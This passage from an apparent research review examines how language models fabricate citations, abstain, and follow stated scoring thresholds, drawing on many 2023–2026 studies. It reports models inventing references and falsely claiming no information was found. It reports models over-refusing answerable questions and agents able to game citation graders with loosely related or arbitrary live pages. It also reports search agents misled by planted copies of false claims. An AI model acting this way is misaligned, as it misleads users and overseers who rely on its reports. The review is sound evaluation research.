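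Berman and colleagues also asked the models for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written, which left them free to omit the name. GPT-5.1 then named nobody 57.8% of the time, but 31% of the names it gave were right under either prompt. That share should have risen if it had been leaving out the names it was least sure of. Kimi-K2.5's figure also stayed the same, at 25%. The summary prompt didn't ask for a name, so the omissions may have had nothing to do with uncertainty. But they reduced right and wrong names in the same proportion, which improves a net score only for a model that was already scoring below zero.

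The rate of missing names also differed between groups. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 8.9% of quotations by white men and 16.0% of those by Black women, although the groups were equally famous by the researchers' measure. It was about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. Accuracy rose with fame for every model, but the differences between equally famous groups suggest that fame doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

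### Whether models can recognise their own inventions

A threshold is useful only if a model has some way to tell a remembered reference from an invented one. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this by questioning models about titles they had just produced. Six models each suggested 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and the researchers searched for the exact titles on the web. The share of titles that didn't exist ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for a version of Meta's Llama 2.

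The researchers then questioned each model in fresh sessions, so it couldn't see its earlier answers. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and calculated the share of yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked three times who wrote it and measured how closely the lists of authors matched. The idea comes from police interviews, in which witnesses who are making something up tend to disagree on details they haven't rehearsed.

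Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887 for the direct method and 0.878 for the indirect one. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. None of the methods was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

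An AUC of about 0.88 could, for example, describe a check that keeps 80% of real titles and 20% of invented ones. Applied to GPT-4's titles, it would reduce the real ones from 53 to 43 per 100 and the invented ones from 47 to nine. The break-even penalty would rise from about 1.1 to about 4.5. So even an imperfect check can make answering worthwhile at a much higher penalty, though still one far below L = 99.

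The indirect method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it in all three sessions to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model can't name its authors correctly. A model that gets only the first author right may add different coauthors each time, which makes this error more likely. Comparing only first authors might reduce these errors, but it wouldn't catch the invented book.

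Repetition is a useful signal in newer models too. Naser found that when a model gave the same reference in at least two repetitions of a prompt, the reference was real 88.9% of the time. Such references are worth giving if L is below about 8. When at least three different models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, but this check relies on comparing models and doesn't show that one model can recognise its own inventions.

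Other researchers have tried to detect fabricated citations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes while it processes a citation. Naboulsi did this with Tülu-3-8B, a small open model. A probe trained on labelled citations distinguished fabricated from real ones on new questions with an AUC of 0.886. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance, so the signal that distinguishes invented citations in this model isn't a general marker of falsehood.

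The signal may be even more specific, differing between the fields of a reference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* trained a separate probe for each field in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba. The probe for authors reached a best AUC of 0.935, but probes trained on one field performed close to chance on the others. This fits the pattern of correct titles with invented coauthors, because a model can hold reliable information about one field and not another. It also favours partial answers, since a model that acted on these signals could give the title and leave out the coauthors.

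However, researchers train probes on thousands of references already labelled as real or fabricated, an advantage the model lacks. The probes' success doesn't mean that the model uses the same information when it decides whether to answer, and Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model "knows" a citation is false. Agrawal and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that models already contain enough information to fabricate less if developers change how the models generate answers. But they also said their own method of repeated questioning takes too much computation to be practical. Reducing that computation would probably require training the model to act on its uncertainty the first time it is asked.

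## When a model can look the source up

A model with a search tool can check a source it remembers before deciding whether to name it or abstain. Checking takes time and computing power, so suppose each check subtracts c points from the model's score.

Suppose a model's candidate source is right with probability 0.7, a wrong answer loses L = 4 points, and a search loses 0.1. Assume for now that the search always reveals whether the candidate is right.

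| Action | Average score |
|---|---|
| Name the source from memory | 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 |
| Abstain | 0 |
| Check, then name the source or abstain | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Checking scores highest because it keeps every right answer and turns every wrong one into an abstention. A perfect check scores p − c on average, which beats abstaining if p is above c and beats naming from memory if p is below 1 − c/L. In this example, the model should search whenever it is between 10% and 97.5% sure. The penalty doesn't affect the score of a perfect check, which is still 0.6 at L = 99, where naming from memory would lose 29 points.

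A model can apply the upper limit only if it can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it answered that it hadn't happened. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live searches are slow and expensive, so chatbots don't run one for every query. A model with outdated information may have too much confidence in its answer to run the search that would correct it.

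### When the check confirms a false source

A search can also return pages that repeat the mistake. Let b be the chance that a check confirms a false source, and suppose that it still confirms every true one. The average score becomes

$$p - L(1-p)\,b - c = 0.6 - 1.2\,b.$$

If the check confirms one in five false sources, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.36. If it confirms half of them, the model does no better than if it had abstained without searching. If it confirms more than about 58% of them, even a confirmed source is less than 80% likely to be right, so the model should withhold it. For a serious accusation, with L = 99, searching is worthwhile only if the check confirms fewer than about 2% of false sources.

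A second search helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. With b = 0.2, requiring two independent confirmations raises the score from 0.36 to 0.45, even after the deductions for both searches. If the second page copies the first, the score drops to 0.26.

*EchoSpec* (2026) tested this problem on search agents, models that run several searches before answering, by adding copies of a false claim to the pages the agents could find. The agents reached the original evidence in 53–72% of searches with one copy but only 20–31% with eight, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped early. When agents facing eight copies never saw the evidence, they accepted the false claim 70–85% of the time. A check that failed that often wouldn't be worth running in the example above. The agents weighed the evidence well when they found it, so the weakness was mainly in how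 they searched.

Misleading search results also make models less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on questions that had no answer. The models abstained 89–99% of the time when everything they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when everything seemed to support one.

### Binary grading after a failed search

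Binary grading gives a model no reason to check a candidate source it already has. With L = 0, naming the source from memory earns 0.7 points on average, while checking it first and then naming it or abstaining earns 0.6. Searching can raise the average score only if it might find a better answer.

Binary grading also doesn't reward a model for admitting that a search failed. Suppose a candidate source has a 70% chance of being right, and the model runs a check that misses 10% of true sources and confirms 20% of false ones. If the check doesn't confirm the candidate, the chance that it is right falls to about 23%. Under binary grading, naming it anyway still earns 0.23 points on average, while "I found no source" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 4 points (L = 4), the same guess loses 2.9 points on average.

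Developers mostly train leading search agents on a binary reward, according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). *EchoSpec* measured how training with this reward affected abstention in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the training, the model abstained on 47% of questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

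### News sources

In February 2025 the Tow Center tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of excerpts from news articles. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Each tool received all 200 excerpts and had to identify the headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers graded the article, publisher and link by hand.

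CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified the source article for 134 of the 200 excerpts, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. It therefore got at most 66 right, for a net score (right minus wrong) of −34 per 100 excerpts or worse. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. Grok 3's responses to the 200 excerpts included 154 citations that led to error pages.

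The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Binary grading would have ranked them above the free tools, but a large enough penalty for wrong answers would have ranked them below.

The researchers submitted each excerpt to each tool only once, and some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Blocking may explain why a tool couldn't find an article, but not why it named another one.

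Later tests show refusals becoming rarer, although they used different tasks, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with the Tow Center's. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The report also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later.

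Assistants now refuse less often, but search has not made the extra answers reliable. In the BBC's own assessments, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. But across all the broadcasters, 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem, and for Gemini the share was 72%. Some assistants also wrongly reported that they had found nothing. For example, ChatGPT falsely told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on the World Cup.

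Chatbots' links were still unreliable in September 2025. Throughout that month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's main Quebec news. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links he received led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

By 2026 the errors were often harder to see. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions and found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its error rates depend partly on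 how reliable that model is.

### Existence, description and support

A citation is sound only if the source exists, the details given for it are correct, and its text supports the claim. A working link shows that a page exists at that address, but the citation's details may still be wrong and the text may not support the claim.

| Check | What the grader compares | What a working link shows |
|---|---|---|
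| Existence | The reference with a catalogue, an archive or the web | That some page exists at that address |
| Description | The stated title, authors and date with the source's own record | Nothing |
| Support | The claim with the source's text | Nothing |

A dead link doesn't prove that the model invented the source, because real pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once been real pages, while none of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy. The archive is incomplete, so some links without a copy may also have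 been real.

The same researchers gave three models a tool for checking links while they wrote their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged as bad. The tool checks only whether a page exists, so a model could pass the check by replacing a dead link with any live page.

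In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the sentence citing it. A language model judged topic and support. The last column gives the penalty per wrong citation at which a model's total score would be zero, if only supported citations counted as right.

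| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 would get full marks if graded on whether its links work, but a score below zero if graded on whether its sources support its claims, with L = 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate of all 14 models, but its citations would still lose points on average at L = 4.

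These support rates may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. The samples may also be small. The study draws on 130 queries, but each model seems to have answered only about 30, because every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of 1/30.

More searching made citations less likely to support the sentences they were attached to. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share that did so fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages after reading many of them. The models may also have made more specific claims after reading more, which would be harder to support.

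Short answers may be easier to support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the AI summaries at the top of Google's results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The most common reason was that the page didn't mention the claim. A source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

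Whether a source is credible is therefore a separate question from whether it exists, is described correctly and supports the claim. Forum AI found that 35% of the chatbots' answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. A chatbot can correctly cite a real propaganda outlet that supports a false claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) raises concerns that Google's medical summaries may use poorer sources than ordinary search does and may make claims that those sources don't support.

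### When the documents don't contain the answer

Many companies use models to answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches the collection and passes what it finds to the model. A fixed collection makes honest abstention easier to test, because researchers can establish that an answer isn't in the documents.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, asked three commercial RAG systems and one model without retrieval 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. They collected one document per question and gave all three RAG systems the same 1,000 documents. The documents turned out to lack the answers to 18 questions, and the researchers kept those gaps as a test. They set the error penalty at L = 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but didn't tell the systems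 about the penalty. They scored any answer to a gap question as −4, even if it was factually correct, because the system couldn't have found it in the documents.

| System | Right answers | Abstentions | Penalised score | Gap questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 9 of 54 |
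| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.933 | Not scored |

Retrieval had by far the largest effect. Among the systems with retrieval, Gemini ranked first by accuracy and OpenAI first by penalised score, though the difference in their penalised scores narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Gemini answered nearly every gap question, even though its instructions included a way to decline.

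The ranking depends partly on the rule for gap questions. Gemini answered 33 of its 54 gap trials correctly from memory, and each of those answers scored −4 instead of 1. Without that rule, OpenAI would still lead at L = 4, by 0.872 to 0.848, but Gemini would lead at L = 1. CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at L = 9 only because of the rule. That matters because the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, as they disclose.

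The rule makes sense for a company that needs answers from its own contracts, where a model's memory is no use. It is harsh for a reader who only wants to know who wrote a book, since a correct name from memory answers the question. Scoring the answer and its source separately would suit both. The model would get credit for the right name and lose points only if it wrongly implied that the documents contained that name.

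CustomGPT.ai's low accuracy shows the opposite problem. It abstained 334 times, but in 289 of those cases the collection contained the answer. Most of these abstentions came when its search returned nothing, so better retrieval would probably have helped more than a model that abstained less readily. Unlike the other two systems, it wasn't instructed to decline, because its platform didn't accept an instruction with each question. This makes its abstentions more striking, but also makes the comparison unequal.

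An attached source did not guarantee a right answer. Outside the gap questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages.

Missing information is only one reason to decline. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, took questions that strong models had answered correctly and altered the question or its documents to introduce one of six defects:

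- an ambiguous wording
- contradictory facts
- a missing fact
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle

The mildest alterations left the question answerable, so a model that refused everything would also do badly. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model gave the right reason for it. Among the leading models, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, Claude fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%.

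A refusal for the wrong reason also counted as a failure in these figures, so the models didn't necessarily invent an answer each time they failed. They often reported that information was missing when the real problem was something else. The difference can matter to a reader looking for an author, who might investigate the conflict if told that the documents name two different people, but look elsewhere if told that the name is missing.

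Some models avoided bad answers by refusing far too often. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet more time to reason improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The defects were artificial, written and checked by language models, though a human expert approved 93.1% of a sample from the single-document test and 88.3% of a sample from the other test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

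### Scoring citations and refusals together

Existing tests often cover only part of the problem. Of those that Onweller and colleagues list, CiteAudit targets fabricated references, CiteME tests whether models can identify the right paper to cite, and AttributionBench tests whether a program can judge if a source supports a claim. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on AttributionBench, so an automatic grader will make mistakes when judging support.

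Training methods can have similar gaps. *To Answer or to Abstain* lets a search agent either answer or finish with "not enough information". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a language model to judge their citations. A factual claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0 for citation recall, the measure of whether claims have sources. The judge's instructions make no exception for a claim that the answer openly labels as unsourced. A separate judge checks whether a cited passage contains key information from the claim, but it can accept a passage that supports only some of the key points. An agent could therefore score higher by citing a loosely related source than by admitting it found none.

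A joint score would need to record whether the source exists, whether its details are right and whether it supports the claim. It would also need to record whether the model searched and whether a suitable source was there to find. One possible scheme is:

| Reply | A suitable source was available | No suitable source was available |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source that passes all three checks | 1 | – |
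| Cites a source that fails any check | −L | −L |
| Searches and reports finding no source | 0 | s |
| Reports a search that it never ran | −L | −L |

Here s is a small reward for correctly reporting that no source was available. Suppose a model has found a candidate that is suitable with probability p, and that otherwise there is nothing to find. Citing it then scores higher on average than reporting no source when

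$$p - L(1-p) > s(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L+s}{1+L+s}.$$

With L = 4, rewarding the model with half a point for a search that correctly found nothing raises the threshold for citing a source only from 80% to about 82%.

The difference between 0 and s discourages a model from reporting failure when a source was available, as ChatGPT did to ZDF. But a grader can apply it only by knowing what the model could have found. In a fixed collection, researchers can check every document, as Do Rosario and colleagues did. On the open web, they can rarely prove that no source exists. A grader there could set s to zero and use the search log to confirm that the model looked. An honest "I found no source" would still score higher than a false citation.

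## Whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt

In most of the tests described so far, models answered without knowing how many points they would lose for a wrong name. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. In their 2026 wording, which Moon reproduces, a prompt with a 75% threshold includes the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct. Under this partial-credit version of the threshold rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

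If the prompt doesn't state a scoring rule, the developer has to choose the same level of caution for all graders and users. Suppose a model is 95% sure who said each of 50 quotations and 60% sure about each of another 50, and both estimates are accurate. The table shows its average total score under two penalties.

| How the model answers | Total at L = 1 | Total at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always names a speaker | 55 | −125 |
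| Names only the speakers it is 95% sure of | 45 | 25 |
| Reads the penalty and applies the matching threshold | 55 | 25 |

A model that adjusts to the stated penalty is best in both columns, which neither fixed policy is. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several thresholds, without asking it for a confidence figure. They also argue that the exact threshold matters less once the prompt states it, because developers can't then object that the penalty was hidden. They would add such rules to established benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when most prominent scores still reward guessing.

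### Frontier models with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested their wording on four frontier models, using the SimpleQA benchmark. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored below 0, the score for always abstaining.

| Model | Points per question at t = 0.75 | Points per question at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
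| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The penalty for a wrong answer rises from three points at the 75% threshold to nine at the 90% threshold, which explains much of the drop between the columns. Still, the models clearly answered too often. Claude Opus 4.5 scored −1.01 at the 90% threshold, so about 80% of its answers were right if it answered every question, and a smaller share if it abstained on some. The same calculation gives lower maximum accuracies for the other three models, so none of the four came close to 90%.

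The scores don't show why a model failed, though. Moon gave the same instructions to OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 questions from a revised version of the benchmark. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions, got all 24 of its answers wrong, and scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's score. A model that answered every question and got about two thirds right would have scored about the same.

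### Permission to abstain and the threshold itself

According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold only if abstaining is an available reply, the model has a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and it compares that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that merely mentions abstaining could raise the abstention rate without the model making any comparison, so Moon varied the wording and the threshold separately.

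The main experiment tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, which gave 12 checkpoints. The models answered 500 short factual questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Some prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

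| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when they should have been more careful.

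A ceiling effect isn't the only reason abstention barely responded to the higher threshold. Abstention had almost no room to rise from 93%, but four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Other wording changes also had larger effects than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. Asking for a reply of only a few words lowered the rate to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and restricts the format of the reply, and Moon can't fully separate those effects. Naming the option probably matters more, since the request for brevity lowered abstention and the permission raised it.

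These models may have had good reason to abstain often, since they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when the prompt told them never to abstain. The problem is that they abstained about as often when a 51% chance of being right was enough to justify answering as when they needed 91%.

### Contradictory decisions

If a model declines to name an author at a threshold of 50% but names one at 90%, the two decisions contradict each other unless its belief about the author changed, because a probability below 50% is also below 90%. Moon looked for these contradictions across five thresholds, from 50% to 99%, in prompts without the "I abstain" line. The share of questions with a contradiction averaged 13.5% and ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3.

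A model can pass this test without following the threshold. OLMo 2 almost always answered, so it had few chances to contradict itself. With the "I abstain" line, the average contradiction rate fell to 2%, largely because the models abstained on nearly everything.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as an abstention. Moon's grading model judged that many replies hadn't attempted an answer, even though their first sentence didn't declare an abstention. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, the three versions of OLMo 3 still contradicted themselves on 32% to 54% of questions, compared with at most 2.3% for the other checkpoints. Moon adds that a stated threshold could change a model's belief about its answer, in which case a reversal wouldn't be a contradiction. The result is strong evidence that OLMo 3 is inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that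 the other checkpoints are.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability. For each of 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and gave the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

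Moon measured how much the higher threshold lowered the probability of giving the answer in cases where the right decision changed, then subtracted the change in cases where the right decision stayed the same. The score would be 1 for a model that followed the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignored the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

When the stated threshold was 50%, OLMo 3's final version was as likely to answer as to abstain at a supplied probability of about 55%. When the threshold rose to 90%, that point also rose, but only to 68%, so the model adjusted by about a third of the necessary amount.

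The checkpoints did better, averaging 0.18, when Moon removed the question and answer and left only an abstract quiz problem. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from having a real answer in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the supplied probability, so the test doesn't isolate their ability to apply a threshold.

Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given a probability and their own answer, but raising the threshold increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could partly compare two numbers in the prompt but didn't apply that comparison to their own uncertainty.

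### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by letting the model answer every question and having a separate program decide which answers to show. Moon tested this with a confidence signal called P(True). The model sees its own answer in a new conversation and chooses between "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". That probability is often too high, so the program corrects it using questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a P(True) of 95% are right 60% of the time, the program treats 95% as 60%.

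This method produced answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the same 500 questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The table compares it with prompts that included the "I abstain" line, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Outside the model: answered | Of those, right | "I abstain" line: answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
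| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

The outside threshold had its clearest advantage at 50%, where L = 1, scoring about 18 points per 100 questions compared with 5 for the "I abstain" line. Most of the gain came from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at the same number of answers, P(True) wasn't clearly better at selecting correct answers. At 75% the difference in score was too small to show which method was better, and at 90% both scored about the same as always abstaining.

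For these results, Moon converted each question's signal using known answers to other test questions. The method was less reliable when Moon based the conversion on known answers from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At the 75% threshold, the program answered 29% of questions and scored lower than the "I abstain" line and lower than it would have by always abstaining. When the conversion was based on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold.

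A program that converts the signal using easy questions will therefore tend to show too many answers to hard ones. The conversion also needs enough known answers. In a separate test with OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the method lost points with 100 known answers and gained points with 200. A developer could check 200 references by hand, but a sample of famous papers would be a poor guide to obscure ones.

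### Training a model to read the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the rule to OLMo 3's final version, using 2,276 trivia questions. Some training prompts stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, and the target reply was an answer if the converted P(True) signal exceeded that threshold and an abstention otherwise. Other training prompts stated no rule or told the model never to abstain.

The trained model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50% and 1% at 75%, which is at least the right order. But at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50%. It had apparently learned how to behave at particular thresholds without learning what a threshold means.

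A version trained on four thresholds did better. It answered 64% of questions when the threshold was 30%, 27% when it was 50% and 5% when it was 75%, and it contradicted itself on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the earlier version. It also scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds that weren't in its training, but no better at 75%. Moon trained this version only once, with more examples as well as more thresholds, so either change could have caused the improvement.

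Both versions stopped abstaining on most questions when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words." At the 75% threshold, that request raised the share of questions answered from 1% to about 94% in the version trained on two thresholds, and from 6% to 93% in the version trained on four. Before this training, the same request raised the model's share from 38% to 97%. Developers often ask chatbots for short replies, so a harmless formatting instruction could undo trained abstention that worked in testing.

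The failure may be partly specific to OLMo 3, since the same two-threshold training seemed to work on another open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Moon trained that model, its score at the unseen threshold of 75% rose from −0.05 to +0.09 points per question, in a single run on 500 questions.

### Other ways of stating the stakes

Other researchers have stated the stakes in different ways. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changed the points for right and wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, a test that changes only the penalty for a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined points for abstaining with a request for stated confidence and a short list of honesty principles. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), whose findings Moon summarises, gave models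 a confidence threshold.

| Study | Models | What the prompt varied | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Tam and colleagues | Six commercial models from 2024 | Points for right and wrong answers | Models refused 6–42% of questions when refusing was always best |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | A penalty from 0.1 to 100 points | Almost none |
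| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B | Points, stated confidence and principles | GPT-5 mini's abstention rose from 3% to 44% |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Large models, including GPT-4o | A confidence threshold | Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10% |

Models struggle partly because they have to combine several tasks. In one case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. When Wu, Tam and colleagues removed the exam question and offered the same points as a bet on one of four boxes, refusals rose from 6–42% to 93–99%. The models could evidently work out the bet, but usually didn't do so while answering a question.

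The researchers then used separate prompts for answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and deciding whether to submit the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with L = 8, this raised the average score from −3.5 to −1.3 points per question. GPT-4o improved from −3.2 to −0.05. Both results were still below the score of 0 that a model would get by always refusing. Putting the same steps into a single prompt didn't consistently help. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored higher with separate prompts.

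Separate prompts made models too cautious when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. If a right answer earns four points and a wrong one loses one, even a blind guess among four options gains points on average, so a model should never refuse. The models still refused some questions, and on GPQA their average score was lower than when the prompt left out the scoring rule.

Wang and colleagues found that stating the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer also made almost no difference. When the researchers afterwards applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of at least 10 points. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it.

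That is only partly right for this exam, because all ten models still scored below 0 after the correction. Their stated confidence was often far too high, so a model that used it to decide when to answer would still answer too often. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, for example, averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. On GPQA, where GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated, the correction brought its score at high penalties just above the score for always abstaining.

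### Paying a model to abstain

In their main test, Zong and colleagues told models that a right answer would score one point, a wrong answer minus one and "I don't know" 0.4. A model with probability p of being right should therefore answer when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when it is more than 70% sure. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA. Zong and colleagues don't report the last column, which applies these payoffs to each row.

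| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 46.7% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM: payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 64.5% | 0.34 |
| Plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 78.0% | 0.45 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0.40 |

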